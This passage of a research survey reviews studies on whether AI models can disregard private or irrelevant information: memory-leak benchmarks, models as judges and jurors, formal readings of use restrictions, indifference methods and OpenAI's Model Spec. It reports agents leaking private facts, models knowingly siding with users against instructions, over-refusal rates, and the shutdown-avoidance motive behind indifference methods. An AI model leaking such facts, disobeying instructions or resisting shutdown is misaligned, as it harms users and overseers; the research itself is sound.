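On average, the 15 agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required items most often (96.6% of scenarios) and also leaked most often (98.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 shared them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can be useful without leaking much. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests. When it did attempt the task, it leaked 32.4% of the time.

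In these tests, the agents received the contents of the apps as text. Goel and Gurevych also had Opus operate the apps itself in 50 scenarios. It produced a message or other output in only 14 of them and leaked in 6. In one, the user asked it to check the to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining". Opus sent all 12 items, including the vet and the dry cleaner. The test counts this as a leak, although Opus arguably did what the user asked.

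The rates are high partly because an automated search generated variations of the scenarios and favoured those in which other models completed the task and leaked information. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat the results as a ranking of agents, not as an estimate of how often agents leak information in ordinary use.

Instructions worked better here than in CIMemories. One prompt told the agent to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for them before writing anything. Across three agents, this cut the leak rate on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of scenarios in which they included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Two other prompts had similar effects. Working out what they may share before writing could help agents that refuse because they are unsure. But the CIMemories tasks involve far more facts, so the same prompts might not work as well there.

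### Conclusions joined from separate memories

A restriction on a fact can fail even if the assistant has never stored that fact. Suppose an assistant saves two notes, months apart:

1. The first note records that the user has an appointment on Thursday, booked under the code C4. It contains no health information.
2. The second note comes from a public directory that the user asked the assistant to summarise. It records that C4 is a clinic's counselling programme, and has nothing to do with the user.
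3. The user asks for a message to a colleague, moving Thursday's meeting. The memory software finds both notes and puts them in the context window.
4. The model matches the two codes and infers that the user is in counselling. It may then give this to the colleague as the reason for the change.

A rule that lists forbidden facts, such as "the user is in counselling", doesn't cover either note. The user may not think to list that fact, because the assistant couldn't have inferred it before saving the second note. Listing every code and appointment would fix this, but the assistant couldn't then help with the diary. The rule would have to cover conclusions about the user's health however the assistant reaches them, and the assistant would have to recognise when it is drawing one.

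The example is simplified from one in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 cases in which a user's conversations together reveal something sensitive that no single conversation reveals. The researchers passed the conversations through six memory systems, then had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, use the stored notes for a task that didn't require the sensitive conclusion. They counted a case as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

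Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across the memory systems. The rate was 22.9% when the model could read the full conversations and zero when it had no history. The memory systems may have leaked less partly because they lost some of the clues. The strict definition also lowers the rates, because it wouldn't count an answer that revealed only that the user was in counselling.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the connections between records matter by replacing the shared names and codes that linked them. In 207 cases where the service, place and date remained visible, making the records harder to link reduced disclosure from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another.

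All these prompts already told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A longer instruction, which warned about combining records, barely changed the disclosure rate for the first system (13.9% to 13.2%). For the second, it roughly halved the rate, from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8%.

These results may not apply to leading assistants. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems. A stronger model might be better at withholding the conclusion but would probably also be better at drawing it.

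### Training models to share appropriately

Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, trained models to reason about which details are appropriate to share for a task. The training used about 700 synthetic examples, each containing some details that the model was allowed to share and some that it was not. After training, several models disclosed less of the information they were supposed to withhold, and they were about as useful as before or more useful. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations.

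The training was less successful on MemJoin. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained this way disclosed fewer sensitive conclusions than the original model but still disclosed some. It also completed fewer of the tasks that depended on the content of the notes, although the training had not reduced helpfulness on the other test. Lan's examples label particular details as shareable or not, which may not prepare a model for a conclusion that appears in none of them.

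*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training a model to be helpful can make it worse at judging which memories are appropriate to use for a task. Such a model might mention a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Influence that these tests miss

CIMemories, AgentCIBench and MemJoin measure only disclosure. In CIMemories, the model that checks the messages counts a fact as disclosed only if the message states all of it explicitly, so a strong hint doesn't count. The other two also count paraphrases, but the private item or conclusion still has to appear in the output. An assistant that always ranked the travelling job last because of the woman's illness, but never mentioned the illness, would get a perfect score on all three. They would also fail to detect the subtler traces that Fairoze and colleagues found in ordinary text.

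Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, come closer to measuring influence. They gave models memories that pointed to one of ten sensitive traits, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, and had them answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model read only the reply and guessed the sender's private traits. They measured how often it guessed the sensitive trait correctly, then subtracted the rate for replies written without the sensitive memories. Those replies come from the ignorant counterpart, so the difference measures the effect of the memories.

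They compared a basic prompt with one that added an instruction not to overshare sensitive information. The table shows how often at least one of five replies gave the trait away, before and after adding the instruction:

| Model | Reply names the trait | Reader can infer the trait | Share of inference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 38% |
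| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 39% |

With the instruction, the first three models almost never named the trait, but the instruction reduced what a reader could infer by at most 38%. Deleting the trait's name from GPT-6.1 Sol's memories made almost no difference, presumably because records of insulin and glucose monitors still suggest diabetes.

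Both prompts told the models to accommodate the user's needs, so this is not quite a failure to disregard the trait. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a work trip and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. A user with diabetes might want the fridge but not want a colleague to know why. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning the medication. Here the illness may affect the request but should not be apparent from it, whereas it should not affect the job ranking at all.

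Other researchers compare a model's decisions instead of a reader's guesses. *Memadapter* (2026) describes running the same tasks with and without a user's memories and counting how many correct answers become wrong when the memories are present. Each task contains everything needed to answer it correctly, and the memories are accurate and relevant but shouldn't change the answer.

Even a harmless preference can affect more than the user intended. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) keeps the facts and the question the same and changes one line of the assistant's memory, for example by adding that the user prefers short, simple answers. The models then leave out information the user needs for the decision, without saying so. A user who wanted shorter answers has not agreed to this omission, and a test for leaked secrets would not detect it.

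A changed answer is sometimes correct, however. *ConMem* (2026) also compares answers with and without memory, and classifies each effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The woman's diagnosis should change her meal plan but not her job ranking, so an assistant that gave her the same meal plan with and without the diagnosis would have failed her.

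## How language models compare with jurors and judges

Researchers could compare a language model directly with jurors by giving it the same trial, such as Engel and colleagues' wiretap case, with and without the judge's instruction. No published experiment of this kind is known. Researchers have put models in the roles of judge and juror, but mostly to test whether the models follow the law or react as people do.

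### Models as judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction, adapted from a real case. The defendant had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. The experiment varied two things:

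- **Precedent:** an earlier decision supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it.
- **Sympathy:** the defendant either regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The defendant's later conduct has little or no bearing on the legal question, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction about 35 percentage points more often than the sympathetic man's. When the precedent supported the conviction, 100% of judges upheld it for the unsympathetic man, compared with 40% for the sympathetic man. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times and upheld the conviction in 96% and 100% of runs.

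None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a reader would have thought they had ignored it. Each version had only about eight judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

GPT-4o also ignored sympathy when the researchers told it to take sympathy into account. In its opinions, it acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation, then dismissed it. Sympathy made a difference only when the prompt told GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this brought it closer to the judges, but by their description, GPT-4o agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

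Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman injured in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar harms under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such awards. Judges had to choose which law applied. In Wyoming, the choice depended on where the accident happened, while in South Dakota it depended on which state had the closest relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

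GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. These are the results for all the models in the two studies:

| Decision-maker | War crimes appeal: did sympathy matter? | Car accident: followed the law |
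|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Yes | 52% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reversed in one of two settings | 92% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| o4-mini | No | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not tested | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | In one of two settings | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not tested |

The settings differ only in how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers, so an effect that appears in only one of them is weak evidence. The signs of sympathy appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. This counts against Posner and Saran's suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed those signs because it read summaries of the longest documents.

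Neither study's main prompt included an instruction to ignore sympathy, so the results show how models respond to an irrelevant fact by default, not whether they can disregard one on request. Sympathy had no measurable effect on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so an instruction to ignore it would have had no measurable effect to remove. Deciding without sympathy doesn't require unusual skill, since law students in an earlier version of the war crimes experiment weren't swayed by it either. Posner and Saran suspect that models learn from their training texts the official account of judging, in which judges apply rules and don't mention sympathy.

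The cap on damages would be a better test of whether a model can disregard information. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought the cap unfair to a badly injured woman. Both Llama models and GPT-4o also tended to avoid it. Under Wyoming's rule, the size of the award is irrelevant to which law applies, so researchers could tell these models to ignore the size and measure how much of the tendency remained.

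### Models as jurors

Models asked to play jurors seem to respond more to irrelevant facts. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying details such as the defendant's race and social status. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than people and less likely to convict in these sexual assault cases, but showed some of the same biases.

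*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is a much larger study. It introduced JuryBench, a benchmark of 500 invented criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Twenty models played jurors with different political views and decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of these pairs, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average, sometimes because the simulated juror took remorse as an admission of guilt.

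Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to research on people, in which most jurors keep their first impression of a case. A juror who can't revise a first impression can't easily disregard a confession that helped form it. But the simulated jurors had no first impression to revise, because each model decided the two versions separately. An unchanged verdict therefore shows only that the statement made no difference to it. To test for lasting impressions, researchers would have to get a verdict, add or withdraw evidence in the same conversation, and ask again.

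JuryBench shows that most models respond to something that shouldn't affect guilt. The statement helped the defendant more when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Since the prompt told each model to play a juror with particular politics, the models may have been playing the role well rather than showing a bias of their own. If so, an instruction to ignore the defendant's background would conflict with the role.

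*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) came closest to testing inadmissible evidence. It used joint trials in which American courts won't rely on an instruction to stop jurors from using one defendant's confession against the other. About 1,200 people read one of four versions of George's statement to the police about a robbery, such as "Me and William committed the robbery," and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find William guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then gave ratings in the role of jurors who matched these people in sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

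The models' ratings differed from the matching people's ratings by an average of 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. The people differed from their own average by 2.03 points, so giving every juror the average rating would have been more accurate than using any of the models. Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average. These scenarios contained no instruction to disregard a confession, but in a trial with such an instruction, this general caution could easily be mistaken for obedience.

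### What can be compared

Most of the comparison therefore has to come from experiments that tested people and models on different tasks:

| Question | Jurors and judges | Language models | How comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the influence does an instruction remove? | Engel and colleagues: 30% to 51% of a wiretap's effect on convictions | Li and colleagues: 48% of a gap in forecasting accuracy | Not directly, because the scales differ |
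| Does a longer or stronger instruction help? | Mixed: a firm admonition backfired in one experiment, but an elaborate instruction worked in another | Mixed: a long policy made a secret number easier to identify, but a warning about checks made a password harder to identify | Poorly: these model results measure traces in text, not decisions |
| Does giving a reason help? | Often, if jurors accept the reason | Not established: some of Tamkin and colleagues' best wordings gave a reason, but that may not be why they worked | Not yet |
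| Does greater ability help? | Legal training gave judges no clear advantage over jurors | Mixed: reasoning models were better at giving outdated answers, but kept a larger unfair advantage in forecasts | Poorly: legal training and a model's general ability are different things |
| Does overcorrection occur? | Yes, among jurors who enjoy thinking hard | Yes: GPT-4.1 turned against the user when told not to favour them | We can compare whether it occurs, but not how often |
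| Does stated reasoning reveal the influence? | Spamann and Klöhn's judges never mentioned sympathy | Karvonen and Marks found no model that gave race or gender as a reason | Fairly well, although only the models had an explicit instruction |

The first row is the most tempting to misread. It seems to put models at the upper end of the human range, but the 48% measures squared errors in forecasts, while the human figures measure changes in conviction rates. Suppose the forecasting models had been certain of every outcome before the instruction. If 52% of the benefit of knowing the outcomes remained afterwards, we can use Zhang and Stadie's rule to find how far the forecasts still moved towards the truth:

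$$w(2 - w) = 0.52 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.31$$

The instruction would then have removed 69% of the shift in the probabilities, but only 48% of the gain in accuracy. We can't predict the effect on a verdict from either number, because a juror has to turn a degree of belief into "guilty" or "not guilty", and a small change in belief can reverse a close verdict without affecting a clear one.

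Percentages also mean different things in the two kinds of experiment. An 80% conviction rate among mock jurors is the share of people who found the evidence sufficient, while the same rate for GPT-4o is how often a single model convicted when asked the same question repeatedly. Posner and Saran point out that their significance tests therefore measure the stability of one model, not differences between independent decision-makers. Running GPT-4o another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of its conviction rate but no information about other models.

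### Cannot and will not in a language model

Jurors fail to disregard evidence partly because they can't undo its effects on their thinking and partly because they think it will help them reach the right verdict. Both explanations may have equivalents in language models. A fact that remains in the context window can still affect a model's activations after the model is told to ignore it. Training also rewards models for accurate or agreeable answers, so even without a motive like the jurors', they may have learned to use any information that helps produce such answers.

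If instructions to disregard information fail mainly because using the information makes answers more accurate, they should fail most with facts that improve the answer and least with useless ones. Kassin and Sommers found roughly this pattern in people, who disregarded an inaudible recording but not one made without a warrant. No matching experiment on models has been found. Accuracy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the password left traces in lists of random numbers even though knowing it doesn't make a random number more correct.

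Christian and Mazor ran two experiments that help separate the explanations. The first resembled handing a juror a transcript with the confession blacked out. They showed GPT-4.1 a case that mentioned race and gender, followed by the same case with both removed, and told it to answer as if it had seen only the second version. The average differences between groups were no longer significant. But GPT-4.1's answers were typically 7.25 log-odds units from those it gave when it had seen only the second version, compared with 3.85 units when it had no instruction. Giving the model the edited case was not enough while the original was still in its context window.

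In the second experiment, the researchers gave each model the answer that a separate copy of it had produced from the edited case. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group and were closer to the copy's than under any other instruction. This suggests that much of the earlier failure occurred because the models could not work out what a copy that saw only the edited case would decide.

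That explanation doesn't cover the disputes in which one side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user, but 76% when it favoured the other person. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes sided with the user knowingly. That may be too strong, because the label on the user's side could have kept shifting the probabilities without anything like a decision to disobey. Still, the model already had the copy's answer, so difficulty in estimating it can't explain the gap. The nearest human case is a juror who understands the instruction and uses the evidence anyway, although a model can be persuaded by a better reason only if its training has made it responsive to reasons.

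### Running the decision again

Experiments on jurors can show how much a piece of evidence influences jurors on average, but not whether it changed a particular juror's vote. With a language model, researchers can run the same loan application with and without a piece of information and measure its influence on that one decision. To rule out random variation, they need to compare the model's probabilities for each outcome or repeat each version enough times.

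If an organisation has a copy of the model that lacks the information, it can use that copy to make the decision, as well as to measure how far an instruction to disregard the information fails. Such a copy usually isn't available when the information is in the model's weights.

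## How to specify a restriction on use

An employer who tells a language model "do not consider the applicant's health" could mean at least four things, and the model can follow one while violating another. Suppose a man applies for a job planning deliveries. His test results are excellent, his work history has a ten-month gap, and his cover letter mentions that he has kidney disease. The model can offer him a permanent job, offer him a six-month contract, invite him to a second interview, or reject him.

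### Four readings of one rule

| Reading of the rule | How the model applies it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mention his health | It expects long absences because of the illness, but writes only that other applicants were stronger | Rejection |
| Do not cite his health as a reason | It needs another reason to reject him and finds only the gap, which the company's guidelines say to ask about | Second interview |
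| Decide as the ignorant counterpart would | It doesn't know why he has a gap, so it allows for the chance that he was ill | Six-month contract |
| Make outcomes equal across health states | It gives permanent jobs to 30% of healthy applicants, so it must do the same for ill ones, and he is among the best of those | Permanent job |

The first reading restricts only what the model writes. That is enough for a letter to a third party, but it doesn't stop the model from using the information when it decides on the applicant's case. The second reading is a little stricter because the model needs a permitted reason for what it does. But a model can often find one, as Claude did when it rejected Todd Baker.

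The third reading is disregard in the strict sense. The fourth is a different policy, because a model can't equalise outcomes between ill and healthy applicants without knowing who is ill. An employer who wants equal outcomes should ask for them directly, since "do not consider health" seems to forbid the model from using that information. Counterfactual fairness would be a fifth reading, in which removing the illness might also remove the gap.

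### Deciding on the permitted facts alone

We can state the third reading exactly. Let *f* be the permitted facts and *r* the restricted one, which here is whether the man is ill. Let *V*(*a*, *f*, *r*) be the value to the company of taking action *a*. The rule is to choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_r P(r \mid f)\, V(a, f, r)$$

The model uses only the permitted facts to work out how likely each possible state of his health is. It then averages the value of each action over those possibilities and picks the action with the highest average. A model with full knowledge would skip the averaging and use only the true value of *r*.

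Suppose that 40% of applicants with test results and a gap like his turn out to be ill. These are the values of each action, in thousands of dollars:

| Action | If he is healthy | If he is ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Six-month contract | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Second interview | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for the contract, for example, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. A model that follows the rule offers him the contract, although it has read that he is ill and the contract will probably lose the company $5,000. If it used the information about his illness, it would consider only the "ill" column and reject him.

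The rule also costs the company money with healthy applicants. If it knew everyone's health, it would give the healthy ones permanent jobs and reject the rest, for an average of 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000. Under the rule it gets $4,000, which is $8,000 less for each applicant with a file like this one. A model trained to maximise the company's profit would therefore learn to break the rule if nothing in its training penalised that.

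The instruction is hard to follow because the formula requires the model to estimate the 40% as if it hadn't read the cover letter, and both people and GPT-4.1 have done badly at similar tasks. If the company knows the figure from its own records, it can put it in the prompt so the model doesn't have to guess.

### Treating the illness as impossible

Another approach is to change the system's rewards so that it gains nothing from using the restricted fact. Stuart Armstrong has worked on such methods, called indifference methods, since 2010. The original concern was that an AI system that knows people may switch it off has a reason to stop them. It would have no such reason if it acted as though nobody would ever switch it off.

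Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for when an agent has accurate beliefs but behaves as if some event were impossible. For example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin could land heads will do the same if it receives a fixed payment whenever heads comes up, because its bets then affect its payoff only if the coin lands tails.

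In general, let *Z* be the event the agent should treat as impossible, let *R* be its ordinary reward, and let *c* be any constant. The new reward is

$$R' = I_Z\, c + (1 - I_Z)\, R$$

where *I<sub>Z</sub>* is 1 if *Z* happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's expected reward is then

$$P(Z)\, c + (1 - P(Z)) \times (\text{expected } R \text{ if } Z \text{ does not happen})$$

As long as the agent can't influence whether *Z* happens, its choices affect only the last bracket, so it chooses as if *Z* could never happen.

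Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Staff check the age of only 1% of the audience. The robot earns an average reward of 0.99 per person by giving everybody a wristband, and about 0.50 by giving them only to people who look old enough. Their solution is to make the reward depend on the robot's actions only when staff check. The robot then acts as if staff will check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

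If we apply effective disbelief to the job applicant, with *Z* as "he is ill", only the "healthy" column of the table counts, so the model offers him a permanent job. The ignorant counterpart would offer him a six-month contract. Effective disbelief treats the illness as impossible, whereas disregard treats it as unknown, so they lead to the same decision only when the possibility of illness wouldn't have changed it.

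A more basic problem is that the construction works only while the agent is uncertain about *Z*, and the model has already read the cover letter. Once it is certain that the man is ill, every action earns exactly *c*, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Calculating the expected reward given that *Z* doesn't happen would require dividing by the probability that it doesn't, which is now zero. In training, this reward would give the model no feedback on applicants it knew to be ill. A developer could instead make the model choose before it reads the letter, but that would withhold the information.

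The agent must also be unable to influence *Z*. A model that conducts interviews can't make an applicant ill, but it can influence whether the applicant mentions an illness. If *Z* is "the applicant mentions an illness" and *c* is generous, the model has a reason to coax applicants into mentioning one. An agent that will bet against an event at any odds takes no precautions against it, which is a serious drawback when the restricted fact is a danger to someone.

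### Inferences, purposes and what the model may say

Even a rule that clearly adopts the third reading leaves several questions open, including how much the model may infer from the permitted facts. The formula uses *P*(*r* | *f*), so it lets the gap count as evidence of illness, and the rule protects the man less as the permitted facts reveal more. Suppose he also lists his work as treasurer of a kidney patients' association, and this raises the probability of illness from 40% to 90%. The contract is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, the other two offers also lose money, and the ignorant counterpart rejects him. With these values, it would reject him at any probability above two-thirds.

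A stricter rule replaces *P*(*r* | *f*) with *P*(*r*), the share of all applicants who are ill. If that is 10%, the permanent job is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 and the contract 8.5, so the model offers him the permanent job. The gap can still count against him if it means that his skills are out of date, but the model may not use the gap or the association as a clue to his health. The rule goes further than disregard, because the ignorant counterpart would have used those clues. It also leaves the company worse off. Among applicants with the original file, 40% are ill, so the company averages 0 from permanent jobs instead of 4 from contracts.

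The law can leave the same question open. In the case of the cancer survivor whose chatbot referred to hospital follow-ups on an insurance form, KC and colleagues note that whether the statute covers indirect signs of the diagnosis depends on its wording. If it does cover them, the insurer may have broken the law without knowing it.

A rule also has to name the purposes for which the model may use the information. The employer may need to know about the man's kidney disease to arrange sick pay or time off for treatment. If a rule describes the permitted purpose too broadly, it restricts nothing. KC and colleagues point out that if a chatbot's declared purpose is "personalised assistance", using a remembered illness to fill in an insurance form would fall within it.

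Listing the permitted uses of a fact is usually safer than listing the forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every future task. If the woman with multiple sclerosis tells her assistant to use her diagnosis only for questions about medication, symptoms and meals, the rule already prevents its use with the job offers. But it would also stop the assistant from using the diagnosis to choose a hotel with a lift, which she might have wanted. The assistant could ask her about tasks that aren't on the list. To apply such a rule, the memory software must store the permitted uses along with the fact. KC and colleagues criticise systems that retrieve memories only because their content seems relevant, since those systems don't record the setting in which the user shared each memory.

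Finally, the rule should state whether the model may say that it has the information. If the model may never mention an applicant's illness, and the applicant asks whether it knew, it has to evade the question or lie. But if it tells the hiring manager that it set aside some health information, the manager learns that such information exists. A sensible compromise is for the model to answer truthfully if the applicant or an auditor asks, but not to mention the information to the manager.

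### What OpenAI's published rules say

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to the German trade publication KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers what the model should do with memories, earlier conversations, files and the results of its tools:

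- The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience.
- It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask.
- It must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know that it has.
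- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately.

The section also adopts contextual integrity. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

This settles several of the questions above, but mostly as they apply to disclosure. The pregnancy example resembles the first reading, since a draft can leave out the pregnancy and still be shaped by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In a harder example, a user would ask which of two projects to volunteer for, and the user's pregnancy might be a reason to prefer the shorter one.

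The document also encourages the kind of influence that is hardest to notice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the section explains how memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. That is usually helpful, but a model that remembers a user's diagnosis could also read a complaint about commuting as a sign of fatigue. According to Mowshowitz, the model should work context in "silently or naturally" when it can. It must explain itself if the user asks, but a user who doesn't suspect any influence won't ask.

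Users can change these defaults with explicit instructions. KIberblick reports that preferences inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. So if the woman tells the assistant to ignore her illness, her instruction should outrank anything it has inferred from her past conversations. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks developers' instructions above users', and Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged. If the company that built her assistant has told the model to tailor every answer to the user's medical history, that instruction would probably override hers.

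OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, separately promises that the company doesn't process sensitive data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". It is unclear whether this covers a memory feature that turns passing symptoms into a lasting diagnosis, since the company could say its purpose was to give better answers.

All of these are statements of intent, and the Model Spec says OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Other developers may prefer to rely on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character.

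### Exceptions for danger

A model that follows a narrow instruction faithfully can leave out something that would save a life. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this in June 2026 with 64 invented descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and also a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. Shin asked four models for a detailed work-up of the nodule, told them to report only the nodule, or asked for all significant findings. The table shows how often they reported the life-threatening one:

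| Model | Detailed work-up of the nodule | "Report only the nodule" | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | About 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | About 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | About 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | About 100% |

The zeros comply with the instruction, which continued "do not mention anything else". The first column is more worrying because that request didn't tell the models to leave anything out. The name "inattentional gap" comes from experiments in which people who are counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. But Shin measured only what the models wrote, so they may well have registered the finding without reporting it.

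More capable models didn't reliably do better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but it returned so many empty answers that only 21 comparisons remained for one instruction and 9 for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time. In one answer, it described the finding as something it "can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". It still reported the finding 96% of the time when the prompt explicitly banned safety warnings and said they would count as failures.

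In these results, telling a model to disregard a fact often leaves much of the fact's influence in place, while telling it not to mention the fact can keep the model from mentioning it at all. A restriction on use is therefore risky if the model could read it as a ban on mention. If a model reads "do not consider health" that way, it might still count the illness against the applicant, and it would not tell anyone about a danger to him.

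A rule therefore needs an exception that permits a warning about danger without letting the restricted information affect the decision. Suppose the travelling job would take the woman to countries that require a yellow fever vaccination. The vaccine contains a live virus, which can be dangerous for people taking some multiple sclerosis drugs. Her assistant should rank the jobs as if it didn't know about her illness, then add a separate warning about the vaccine. In its 2025 document, OpenAI promises users of its own products "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", but that doesn't clearly require a model to volunteer a warning that the user has told it to leave out.

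The exception also needs limits, since an employer could call almost any illness a safety risk. It could cover only serious and reasonably likely physical harm, and require that the warning go to the person at risk instead of the manager deciding whether to hire them.

A second model can look for such dangers. Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check GPT-4o mini's nodule reports against the original descriptions, and it caught the missing finding in all 24 cases. It also raised an alert in 3 of 24 cases with no hidden danger, though it didn't invent an emergency in any of the three. At that rate, 1,000 harmless applications would produce about 125 unnecessary warnings, although 24 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In hiring, the second model could read the whole application but take no part in the decision.

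For the delivery planner, the full rule might read:

> Decide as you would if the application contained no statement about the applicant's health. Do not use gaps, memberships or anything else as evidence of illness, but you may consider what they show about skills and experience. Use health information only to arrange adjustments or leave after an offer. Do not tell the hiring manager that you have it. If the applicant or an auditor asks, tell them that you have it and what you were told to do with it. If it suggests a serious physical danger, warn the applicant separately and do not change the decision.

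This wording is untested, and its length could be a disadvantage, as it was for the long confidentiality policy that Fairoze and colleagues tested. The company could shorten the prompt by moving parts of the rule elsewhere. For example, its software could decide who sees which message, and the second model could issue warnings.

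## Withholding or removing the information instead

A model that never reads the delivery planner's cover letter can't mark him down for his kidney disease, so it needs no instruction to ignore the disease. But withheld information can still reach the model in other ways, and some facts are hard to withhold.

### Filtering memories before the model reads them

An assistant's software chooses which saved notes to put in the context window, so it can leave some out. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes basing that choice on who was present when the assistant learned each fact:

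1. When the assistant saves a fact, the software labels it with everyone who was in the conversation, always including the assistant's owner.
2. Before each reply, the software checks the channel's records to see who is in the conversation now. If the records are missing or contradictory, it assumes that anyone might be there.
3. It puts a fact in the prompt only if everyone now present is on the fact's label.
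4. It saves the exact prompt and its reason for including each fact, so that an auditor can check them.

Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis discusses her diagnosis in a chat with her sister and the assistant. The assistant can use the diagnosis whenever the two of them talk to it again, even in a different app. If a colleague joins, the software leaves the diagnosis out.

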